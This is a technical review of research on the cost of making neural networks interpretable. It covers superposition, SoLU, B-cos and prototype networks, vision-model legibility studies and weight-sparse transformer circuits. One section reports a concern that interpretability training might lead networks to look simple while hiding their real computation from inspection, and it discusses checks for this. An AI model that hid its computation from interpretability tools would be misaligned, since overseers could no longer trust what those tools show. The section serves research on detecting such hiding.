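*Interpretability isn't free* argues that the number of useful concepts has no natural limit, because training can always split them more finely and save a tiny amount of loss each time. If so, adding neurons would never get rid of superposition. The numbers for real models are at least compatible with this. Adler and Shavit cite a study that found about twelve million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. The study's researchers thought the full set was probably orders of magnitude larger.

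### Mixing by accident

Some of the mixing in trained networks may not be useful. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) found that some neurons ended up with two features even in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on the same project, explains how this happens. The network is similar to the compression model of Elhage and colleagues, except that exactly one feature is active in each example and training penalizes the total size of the activations. The weights start out random, so every feature is weakly linked to every neuron. Training strengthens each link in proportion to its size, while the penalty weakens all links by the same amount. Strong links therefore grow and weak ones disappear, until each feature is linked to only one neuron, usually the one with the strongest link at the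 start.

Two features can start out with the same strongest neuron. With m neurons, the chance of this is 1/m for any given pair, and n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so we expect about n²/(2m) collisions. In half of them, the two features' links to the neuron have the same sign, so the features interfere and at least one has to move off the neuron. In the other half, one feature makes the activation positive and the other makes it negative. A ReLU at the output can then keep their signals separate, so nothing pushes either feature off the neuron. This leaves roughly n²/(4m) neurons with two meanings.

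For 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about 250 mixed neurons. With 10,000 neurons there would still be about 25, and reducing the expected number to one would take 250,000. Adding width is therefore a very inefficient way to remove this kind of mixing. Intervening in training may work better. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, copying a mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and training for longer, in the hope that each copy will take over one of the features.

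A commenter on the report pointed out that the result may depend heavily on two features never being active together, and predicted that mixing would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes overlapped. The two-feature example supports the first point. When features overlap with probability p², a shared neuron has an error of p²/3, which creates some pressure to separate them during training. But at p = 0.05 the error is only 0.0008, and it shrinks rapidly for rarer features, so the pressure might be too weak to matter within a normal training run. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, and agreed that someone should test the idea.

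The final paper calls for measurements of how performance trades off against polysemanticity in real networks. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the mixing in a language model is there to save space and how much is accidental.

### Toy networks that became clearer at no cost

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tried to remove unnecessary mixing. They used 512 features, each active in one example out of 64, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed these into 64 numbers. They trained a network with a layer of 1,024 neurons to recover the original 512 values from those 64 numbers.

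A neuron's score was its largest response to any one feature divided by the sum of its responses to all 512, with each feature activated separately. A neuron counted as monosemantic if its score was above 0.999.

Networks trained with different learning rates, which set how much the weights change at each step, reached the same loss but differed greatly in legibility, at least by this measure. At low rates, most neurons responded to many features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

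The monosemantic neurons had negative offsets. A neuron with a negative offset outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, so faint interference from other features doesn't activate it. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started new networks with all the offsets shifted down by 1. No neuron was active at first, which would have stopped training, so they let the offsets drift slowly back towards zero until the neurons began to respond. They switched the drift off for the second half of training. With this change, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, and the loss was about the same as before.

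Even these networks kept a band of neurons that responded to most features. The band had 65 neurons in networks with 64 inputs, 33 in those with 32, and 130 in those with 128. The researchers found that it computed a linear function that adjusted the network's confidence in its answers. They could not explain the algorithm in the most heavily mixed networks, which reached the same loss.

The effect on loss depended on the number of neurons.

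| Neurons | Loss with the negative offsets, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | no visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | slightly higher |
| more than 512 | slightly lower |

This fits the theory fairly well. When a network has more neurons than features, mixing features has no benefit, and separating them might even help. When it has fewer neurons than features, separating them reduces capability. The loss was small here because the method only encouraged separation. It still let the networks keep features that had no neuron to themselves, whereas the two-feature example forces the network to drop them.

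The networks that became more monosemantic without a higher loss still needed more computing power. Each neuron adds 576 input and output weights, so going from 512 neurons to 1,024 raises the total from about 295,000 to 590,000. The loss had nearly stopped improving by then, and the extra neurons mostly made the network more monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues tried to save computation by removing connections at random, but removing even a modest share raised the loss so much that dense layers performed better for the same amount of computation.

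The tasks are also much easier than language. In one harder task, the network had to compute the absolute difference between two sets of features. Negative offsets alone were not enough, and the researchers also had to make them drift more slowly. But the more monosemantic networks performed better on that task, with a lower loss. The results also depend on features being rare. Once about 128 features were active at the same time, twice the number of inputs, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

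### The SoLU experiment

A few months earlier, a team at the AI company Anthropic had tried something similar in language models with up to 50 billion parameters. In *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), they replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives the largest numbers nearly all of the total. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its share leaves a list with one strong activation, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), almost unchanged, but shrinks a signal spread evenly across four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), to a quarter of its size. This puts a feature that relies on many neurons at a disadvantage to one that has its own neuron.

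The team tested five model sizes to see whether this made neurons easier to interpret. At each size they picked 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one. For each neuron, an evaluator who didn't know which model it came from spent a minute or two reading about 20 passages that strongly activated it. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

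In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons in each group, that nine-point difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The 25-point gain in the smaller models is far too consistent to be chance. The team didn't know why the largest model benefited less, but one guess was that its neurons represent more sophisticated concepts, which are hard to recognise in two minutes.

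SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The team then added layer normalisation after the activation function, which subtracts the average of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The models then performed like ordinary ones within 5% of their size, a difference of about 0.01 nats in most cases, and training slowed by less than 1%. The interpretability seemed to require almost no loss of performance or training speed.

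Layer normalisation also undoes much of SoLU's effect. It removes the overall scale of its input, so (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) both become (1, −1, 1, −1). If no strong signal is present, the normalisation enlarges the spread-out signal that SoLU shrank. Mixed features can therefore get through as small activations, which an evaluator who reads only the strongest examples will miss.

One team member checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. After normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The sorting was not blind, and he checked only one neuron. Performance fell when the team suppressed mixing and recovered when they allowed it again, which they took as circumstantial evidence for superposition.

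They later added a warning that they had become more pessimistic about their measure. A neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active, particularly if the design favors clean strong activations. So the rise from 35% to 60% doesn't show that the interpretability tax is zero, even though loss didn't increase. The version that came closer to suppressing the mixing performed like a much smaller model.

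### Could the pressure hide computation?

*Interpretability isn't free* quotes the writer Gwern, who replied to the SoLU work by calling its result "extremely concerning for safety". He asked whether every interpretability method might reward networks for looking simple while hiding their real computation. He compared this to CycleGAN, an image-conversion network that learned to hide information in its output images.

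Training lowers the loss by any available means, so a penalty on one kind of mixing makes the network more likely to use other means. This doesn't require deliberate deception. Roughly this happened with SoLU, although the evidence there shows extra features passing through weak activations, not a separate hidden algorithm. A commenter on the post suggested, more hopefully, that clear interfaces between the parts of a network might improve it by helping it escape poor solutions. The absolute-difference task of Jermyn and colleagues is a small example where clarity and performance did go together.

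Later work has clarified how to check for hidden computation. Hänni and colleagues proved that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. Finding a concept in a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. In their survey, Shi and colleagues treat finding a feature and explaining what it does as separate claims, and the second requires changing the feature and observing how the output changes.

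A stricter check is to remove everything the explanation leaves out, as Gao and colleagues did when they isolated the circuits in their language models. If the removed parts were doing essential work, the loss would rise. The check doesn't rule out mixed concepts inside the circuit.

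## Penalties and designs for legible units in image models and small networks

Training can favour legible networks directly if legibility is part of what it minimises. An interpretability regularizer adds a penalty to the loss:

minimise L(W) + λ · Ω(W)

W stands for the network's weights, Ω(W) is a score for how hard the network is to understand, and λ sets how much that score counts. Researchers train networks with several values of λ and plot accuracy against Ω to get a trade-off curve.

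If training always found the true minimum, raising λ could never make Ω go up or the training loss go down. Suppose network 1 is best at λ₁ and network 2 is best at a larger λ₂. Then

L₁ + λ₁Ω₁ ≤ L₂ + λ₁Ω₂
L₂ + λ₂Ω₂ ≤ L₁ + λ₂Ω₁

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(Ω₂ − Ω₁) ≤ 0, so Ω₂ ≤ Ω₁. The first line then gives L₂ ≥ L₁. Accuracy on new data can still rise with λ, because a penalty can reduce overfitting.

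A sweep over λ can also overstate the tax. Suppose that only three networks are possible, with losses of 0.30, 0.37 and 0.40 and scores of 40, 20 and 5. No value of λ selects the middle network, because the first has the lowest total when λ is below about 0.0029 and the last has the lowest total above that. A developer who needs a score of 20 or less would therefore choose the last network and estimate the tax at 0.10, although the middle network meets the requirement with a tax of 0.07. Minimizing the loss with Ω limited to 20 would select the middle network.

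### Networks that a small decision tree can imitate

Wu, Hughes and colleagues introduced an early regularizer of this kind in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017). They trained a decision tree to reproduce a network's yes-or-no predictions, then used the average number of tests it applied per example (the average path length) as the penalty. Training requires calculating how a small change in each weight affects the penalty, which a decision tree doesn't allow, so they trained a second small network to estimate the average path length from the first network's weights and penalized the estimate.

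The tests of tree regularization used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. The data were hourly measurements from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, treatment records of 53,236 people with HIV, and speech from 630 people. On the sepsis data, at path lengths of 2 to 10, tree regularization gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than standard penalties on weight size. It also usually beat a standalone decision tree.

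These gains are over other models with equally short trees, so they don't show that trees can be kept short without losing performance. The recurrent network needed an average path of 60 questions to reach an AUC of 0.88 when predicting which patients would need a ventilator. Combining it with a simpler model that sorts hours into clusters cut this to 28, not counting the work of interpreting the clusters.

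A bigger problem is that each point on the curve pairs the network's accuracy with the tree's legibility, and these are different models. The tree agreed with the network on 81% to 93% of test examples across tasks, with the lowest agreement for deaths in hospital. A sepsis specialist noticed that the tree for this task gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk of death, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. But this tree disagreed with the network on about one prediction in five, so some of the odd predictions may have been the tree's mistakes rather than the network's.

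The extra computation averaged under 4%, because Wu and colleagues retrained the estimator only once every 25 passes through the speech data. A pass with retraining took 3,977 seconds instead of 2,116. Using a tree as the standard is a more serious limitation. The penalty would count heavily against the 20-neuron network for the odd-or-even task, because a tree needs 20 questions to imitate it. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) partly addressed this by allowing separate trees for different regions of the input, which people define in advance. Neither version helps much with photographs, since a question about one pixel means little to a reader.

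### Neurons that respond to one class

For images, researchers have more often looked at individual neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether image classifiers need neurons that prefer one class, such as dogs. They gave each neuron a selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for one that responds only to its favourite. At 0.35, the average in their ordinary network, a neuron responds about twice as strongly to its favourite class as to the rest.

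They subtracted α times the average index from the loss, so a positive α rewarded selectivity and a negative α discouraged it. The main test used ResNet18, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small pattern detectors across an image), on a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection.

- With α = 0, accuracy was 51.57%.
- With α = −1, selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%.
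- With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in ordinary training.
- With positive α, accuracy fell even at the smallest value tested, and reached about 25% at α = 5.

On CIFAR-10, reducing a different network's selectivity by more than half had no effect on accuracy, and removing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about two points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

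A network could reduce the negative penalty by spreading each class preference across several neurons, where the index would not detect it. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not just redistributed their class preferences across linear combinations of neurons. The search covered only linear combinations, so it could have missed preferences encoded in more complicated ways.

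The experiment is good evidence that class selectivity reduces capability, but it provides little evidence about monosemantic neurons in general, because a neuron can be legible without standing for a single class. A neuron that responded equally to all six kinds of animal in CIFAR-10, and to nothing else, would have an obvious meaning but a selectivity index of only 0.29. The positive penalty would push the network to break up this useful neuron.

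### Short connections and modules

Another kind of penalty targets the wiring. If each neuron has a position in space, the developer can charge for long connections with a penalty such as

Ω(W) = Σ |weight| × length of the connection

Neurons that work together then tend to sit close together, and the network may separate into modules that a person can study one at a time. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) cite Brain-Inspired Modular Training, a method of this type, as making small networks more modular and interpretable with only a slight loss of performance. That result covers only small-scale tasks.

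Seet and colleagues argue for going further and building the locality into hardware. Chips that could send less information between distant parts would rule out densely tangled networks, and more capable individual units would have to make up for the lost communication. They expect such systems to compete only on smaller datasets, and they argue by analogy with tree and additive models without presenting a trained system. The brain, their example of localised hardware, counts partly against them. They concede that its workings are hard to call interpretable in the sense used for machine learning models, and attribute this to a mismatch between what biological neurons compute and the functions people use to describe things. More powerful artificial units could have the same problem.

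### Classifying by resemblance

A designer can also build the constraint into the network instead of penalising violations. A prototype network classifies an image by comparing its parts with stored examples:

1. An ordinary image network, the backbone, turns each region of the image into a list of numbers.
2. A prototype layer compares these lists with stored ones that represent parts of training images, such as the crest of a particular bird. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the closest region.
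3. A final layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to score each class.

A user can inspect the prototypes behind a decision and object to a bad one, such as one that shows the background instead of the bird. Removing it used to require retraining the network. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) instead compute a large set of near-optimal networks in advance, so the user can choose a network without that prototype.

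Computing the full Rashomon set of a deep network is infeasible, but part of it can be approximated by fixing the backbone and the prototypes and varying only the final weights. The loss is then a convex function of those weights and is approximately quadratic near its minimum, so the near-optimal weights roughly fill an ellipsoid. Dropping a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which restricts the weights to a plane. If that plane doesn't intersect the ellipsoid, no choice of the remaining weights keeps the loss within the tolerance.

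The shape of the ellipsoid comes from a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, the matrix would have 160 billion entries. Letting each prototype count only towards its own class reduces that to four million. It also makes the reasoning easier to read, because failing to look like one bird no longer counts as evidence for another.

Donnelly and colleagues tried this with six backbones on each of three image datasets (birds, cars and dogs). Computing the set took under 20 minutes in every case. They then removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes, and accuracy on test images held steady. In one example, deleting a prototype roughly doubled the weight on another that looked fairly different, so the network classified images on a different basis with similar accuracy.

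This is a rare direct demonstration, in image models, that a person can choose among equally good models based on legibility. But the choice is narrow. Deleting the prototypes and refitting the final layer also preserved accuracy, which suggests that many prototypes were redundant. Every network in the set also shares one backbone, which determines what counts as similar, so a user can see that the network matched two patches but not why. The comparisons were only between prototype networks, so they don't measure how the design's accuracy compares with an ordinary classifier's.

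### B-cos networks

B-cos networks have a better-measured tax. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the basic calculation that each neuron performs. An ordinary neuron's weighted sum equals the length of its weight vector w, times the length of its input x, times the cosine of the angle θ between them. A B-cos neuron fixes the length of w at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B:

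output = |x| · |cos θ|^B · sign(cos θ)

With B = 2, weights at 60 degrees to the input produce a quarter of the maximum output instead of half. A neuron can respond strongly only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as its input, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that matter for the task.

The output also equals |cos θ|^(B−1) times the ordinary weighted sum. For any one input, the neuron therefore acts as if it had a fixed set of weights. Take the input (3, 4) and weights (0.8, 0.6). The cosine is 0.96, so with B = 2 the effective weights are 0.768 and 0.576 and the output is 4.608, of which each input contributes exactly half. A stack of such layers is a chain of matrix multiplications, which collapses into a single matrix:

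f(x) = W(x) · x

For a photograph, the score for "dog" is then an exact sum of contributions from the pixels. Exactness alone doesn't make the sum legible. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to networks that process graphs, points out that ReLU networks can be rewritten in a similar way, but their effective weights don't generally line up with the input in a meaningful way.

To test legibility, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive contribution to each class came from the photograph of that class. B-cos networks scored close to the maximum. On the full ImageNet task, three of the four designs they converted to B-cos networks lost 1.1 to 1.9 points of accuracy, and the fourth gained 0.6. Training for twice as long closed a gap of 1.1 points. B-cos networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run, so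 in that case the penalty was mostly extra computation rather than lost accuracy.

The extended study, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), covered many more designs, including vision transformers, which treat patches of an image like tokens of text. The table shows some of its ImageNet accuracies.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
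| Vision transformer, Tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | −10.3 |
| Vision transformer, Small | 74.4% | 69.2% | −5.2 |
| Vision transformer, Base | 75.3% | 74.4% | −0.9 |
| Vision transformer, Large | 75.8% | 75.1% | −0.7 |
| ResNet-50, short training | 76.1% | 75.9% | −0.2 |
| ResNet-50, long training | 80.9% | 79.5% | −1.4 |
| ConvNext-Tiny, long training | 82.5% | 77.5% | −5.0 |

The first four rows are weak evidence that the gap disappears with scale, because the ordinary transformers had almost stopped improving by the Base size, which gave the B-cos versions a chance to catch up. The B-cos Base model only matched the ordinary Small one. The ResNet-50 gap grew when both versions got a better training recipe, so comparing against a lightly trained baseline can make the gap look too small. The ConvNext gap may look too large because ConvNext's designers had tuned the recipe for the ordinary version.

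Part of the drop in performance comes from removing the neurons' adjustable offsets (biases), which the exact summary can't include. When the researchers also removed the offsets from ordinary convolutional networks, most did no better than the B-cos networks.

Making a trained network interpretable often takes less compute than training an interpretable one from scratch. *B-cosification* (2024) reports that five of twelve converted networks were more accurate than the originals, but the conversion included up to 90 more passes through the data, which the originals didn't get. The most accurate original, a ResNet-50, fell from 80.9% to 77.3% accuracy after conversion.

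W(x) is a different matrix for every image, so it shows which pixels counted in one decision but not how the network would treat the next image. It also reproduces any quirks in the network. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) traces grid patterns in the explanations to the way the network shrinks images between layers. *FaCT* (2025) tries to make the exact sum run over concepts instead of pixels by adding sparse autoencoders.

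### Reading a flat stretch of the curve

Like λ, the power B controls how strongly the design favours alignment. Böhle and colleagues increased it step by step in a network for CIFAR-10.

| B | Accuracy | Change from B = 1, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% | – |
| 1.25 | 93.8% | +0.3 |
| 1.5 | 93.7% | +0.2 |
| 1.75 | 93.7% | +0.2 |
| 2 | 93.2% | −0.3 |
| 2.25 | 92.6% | −0.9 |
| 2.5 | 92.4% | −1.1 |

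Accuracy stays flat up to 1.75 while the grid test improves substantially, so localisation seems to improve over that range without reducing accuracy. Differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points mean little here, because random choices alone changed the accuracy of Apicella and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks by 0.4 points.

A flat stretch shows only that the network improved on the plotted metric without losing capability. If the network can satisfy the metric without becoming easier to understand, interpretability will seem to require less loss of capability than it does, as may have happened with SoLU. Similarly, some B-cos networks used the border of the image to raise the scores of all classes, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong ones. The pixel contributions still added up exactly, but they highlighted the border. The researchers had to change the training targets to stop this.

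A metric that excludes useful and readable structure overstates the capability lost to interpretability. The result of the selectivity experiment depends heavily on the definition of legibility. Someone who defined a legible neuron as a class-selective one would report a large loss, while someone who preferred low selectivity would report a two-point gain in accuracy from the same networks.

One safeguard is to judge the finished network by a measure that wasn't used to train it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers automatic scores for how clear a unit's meaning is and how many meanings it has, and compares them with human judgement in user studies. If developers trained networks to score well on these, they would need a different measure to check the result.

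### Do larger vision models have clearer units?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports that larger scale alone does not make vision models easier to interpret. This counts against the idea that larger models might need no penalty because they have room to give each feature its own neuron. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. The study collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models.

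The models had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, were trained on about a million to 400 million images, and reached about 60% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet. People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. When participants saw synthetic images designed to activate the unit, rather than real photographs, their scores tended to be lower for more accurate models.

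The 80% figure overstates how interpretable all nine models are, because the new images were the most extreme in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images with two of the models, performance dropped sharply. People understood what activated a unit most strongly but not how it behaved in general.

The test also had a flaw that could change the ranking of models. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated it with reference images that carried almost no information about what activated the unit. Guessing would have given 50%, but people scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably by ruling out the wrong answer. In the original test, people had scored 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the scores in the repeated test puts the transformer ahead, by about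 27 points to 23.

They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers. Their replacement test showed people where each feature was active in nine images, then asked them to click on it in a new image or describe it in words, so there was no wrong option to rule out. Two of the models had been trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained for general use. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. A click score of 50 is chance level.

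| Model | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Base | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Supervised, Small | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below the supervised model of the same size. People felt most confident about DINOv2, which came last on both tests, so people's confidence that they understand a feature is poor evidence that it is legible.

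Colin and colleagues conclude that this gap isn't a trade-off for capability, because legibility had no significant correlation with performance on any of three image tasks. Six models are too few to support that conclusion, since a correlation across six points has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant. For classification and segmentation, all the correlations were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, which is consistent with a moderate trade-off. For the third task, grouping the parts of an object, they were close to zero. The supervised models may also have had an advantage, since the features came from ImageNet images and mattered for ImageNet classification, the task those models had trained on.

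Legibility did correlate strongly, at 0.82 to 0.99, with how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the image. The click test partly builds this in, because a small target is easier to understand from a heatmap, but the written descriptions showed the same pattern. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link of this kind among individual neurons, so it may hold only for differences between whole models or for features from sparse autoencoders. DINOv3, whose training explicitly promotes local features, scored nearly nine points higher than DINOv2 on the click test and is one of the most capable models in the group. But the two models differ in other ways, and nobody has yet trained a matched pair, with and without the pressure towards local features, to measure its effect on capability.

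## Transformers trained with few connections or few active features

Researchers have come closer to a matched comparison for language models than for vision models, which still lack one. They have trained interpretable transformers alongside ordinary ones and measured how much more compute the interpretable ones needed. Limiting the connections between neurons takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary training. Limiting how many features can be active at once takes roughly 8 to 30 times as much, but makes less of the network interpretable than limiting connections does.

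### Inside a transformer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each position in the list is a channel. At the start, the list depends only on the token itself. Each layer computes an update from the lists and adds it to them. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token up to and including the current one. It multiplies the query by each key and converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of the values, so a token contributes more when its key matches the query.

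The other main component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a layer of neurons that works on one token at a time. In a dense model with 2,048 channels, each MLP neuron reads from and writes to all of them. A person would have to make sense of 4,096 weights to follow one neuron completely.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues train models on Python code and reduce that number by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. The network starts out dense, and the share of non-zero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a network that spreads one concept over many channels has fewer left for everything else, so training favours compact representations.

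One component stays dense, a table that adjusts the prediction based only on the most recent token. The table has about four million entries, but their meaning is simple, and the sparse weights no longer have to encode which tokens commonly follow each other.

In each of the 20 test tasks, the model chooses between two continuations. In one task, it predicts whether `.add` or `+=` should follow a variable's name, which depends on whether earlier code made the variable a set or a string. To find the circuit for a task, the researchers keep the weights fixed and run a second round of training to learn which nodes they can remove. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. To remove a node, they freeze it at its average activation. The target loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right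 answer.

At about the same pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense one. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the rest of the network didn't contain a good substitute.

### How the model closes a quotation

A Python string must close with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. After `print('hello`, the next token should be `')`, not `")`. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

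1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is always about the same positive number. The head therefore attends to the token with the largest key, which is the opening quote.
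4. The head copies that token's value to the end of the string. A positive value makes a double closing quote more likely, and a negative one makes a single quote more likely.

This is about as legible as a neural network gets, but the explanation is complete only for this task. The neurons and attention channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9. Treating the query as constant is also a simplification. Over all the pretraining text, replacing the query with a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147. The constant therefore misses about 18% of what the query contributes.

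A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One of its channels is active at every opening bracket, and an attention head averages that channel over the text so far. A high average indicates a nested list. The average falls as a list continues without new opening brackets, so this explanation predicts that the model will mistake long nested lists for flat ones. For example, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2 after 10 tokens but 0.05 after 40, which is lower than the 0.1 for a flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens.

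The sparse model made the predicted mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit is, because the researchers hadn't used those inputs to find the explanation. The circuit is harder to isolate, though. Its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simple description leaves out components with another 1,217. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied by hand, which they had picked because they looked simple.

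### Wider networks with the same number of connections

At a fixed width, networks with smaller circuits have higher loss, but Gao and colleagues found that widening the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same reduces both circuit size and loss. Each neuron then has fewer connections, and those connections can be arranged in more ways.

Widening a sparse model takes more compute, even though it appears to avoid the trade-off between interpretability and capability. Doubling the width quadruples the number of entries in each matrix, and the computer multiplies all of them, including the zeros. A chart of loss against circuit size doesn't show this extra compute.

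Gao and colleagues couldn't keep models legible beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The models with the smallest circuits also weren't the most legible in every respect. A node that works as an on-off switch is easier to describe than one whose exact strength matters, but replacing every node in a circuit with such a switch did less damage in models with more non-zero weights, which had larger circuits.

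### Where the factor of 100 to 1,000 comes from

Gao and colleagues don't divide their estimate into parts, but their discussion of hardware allows a rough attempt.

If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, the computer does 1,000 multiplications for each useful one. If each non-zero weight were as useful as a weight in a dense model and both models trained on the same text, the sparse model would need 1,000 times the compute to match the dense one, with all the excess going to multiplications by zero. The reported factor could therefore arise even if sparsity itself made each non-zero weight only slightly less useful. The theory of superposition also suggests that this effect is very small for simple logical tasks. Testing this would require comparing the losses of sparse and dense models with equal numbers of non-zero weights and otherwise equally good training.

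Skipping the zeros is difficult on current chips. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units designed for dense matrices, but only about 60 trillion in its general-purpose units, which can skip zeros. If only one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, the general-purpose units could in principle still finish about 60 times faster than the dense-matrix units. Moving data would reduce that advantage, but running a sparse model could still become much faster.

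Training would gain less from skipping zeros. Each training step requires three large multiplications for every weight matrix, and two of them could skip the zeros. The third multiplies two dense matrices to calculate how the loss would change with every possible weight, including those currently at zero. The algorithm uses the result to decide which connections to bring back. Even if the other two multiplications took no time, training would be only three times faster. A larger speedup would require approximating the third.

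Some of the excess comes from immature training methods. Many neurons stop activating, which wastes compute. The long dense phase at the start would take a huge amount of compute in a large model, although Gao and colleagues got a similar final loss when they removed most connections within the first few steps. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reports code that trains about three times as fast as Gao and colleagues' code.

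Better software and training could therefore reduce the factor considerably, but Gao and colleagues don't expect it to reach 1. Even a chip built for sparse models would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, taking up room that a dense chip could use for arithmetic. They conclude that the method will never produce a frontier model. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team writes that having to train a new model is a downside they accept in return for very clean circuits. The team has also tried linking sparse models to existing dense ones.

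### Circuits that the original model doesn't use

Removing everything outside a circuit is an imperfect test of how the full model works, because the removal can create a mechanism that the full model never used. Drori found several examples in two-layer sparse models trained on children's stories.

The main result mostly replicated. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three language tasks, and two of them did on the third. But the same pruning method found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit needed about 30 nodes to exceed 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version with "he" and "she".

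Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the gender of the first name. Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed with a shortcut, choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model still got 81% right when both names had the same gender, so it wasn't using this shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random choices and kept the 77 runs with a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits were wrong almost every time on same-gender names because they had learned the shortcut.

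Individual nodes also changed function. One node activated on male names in the full model and, with the opposite sign, on female names in the pruned one. Someone who studied only the pruned circuit would have mislabeled that node.

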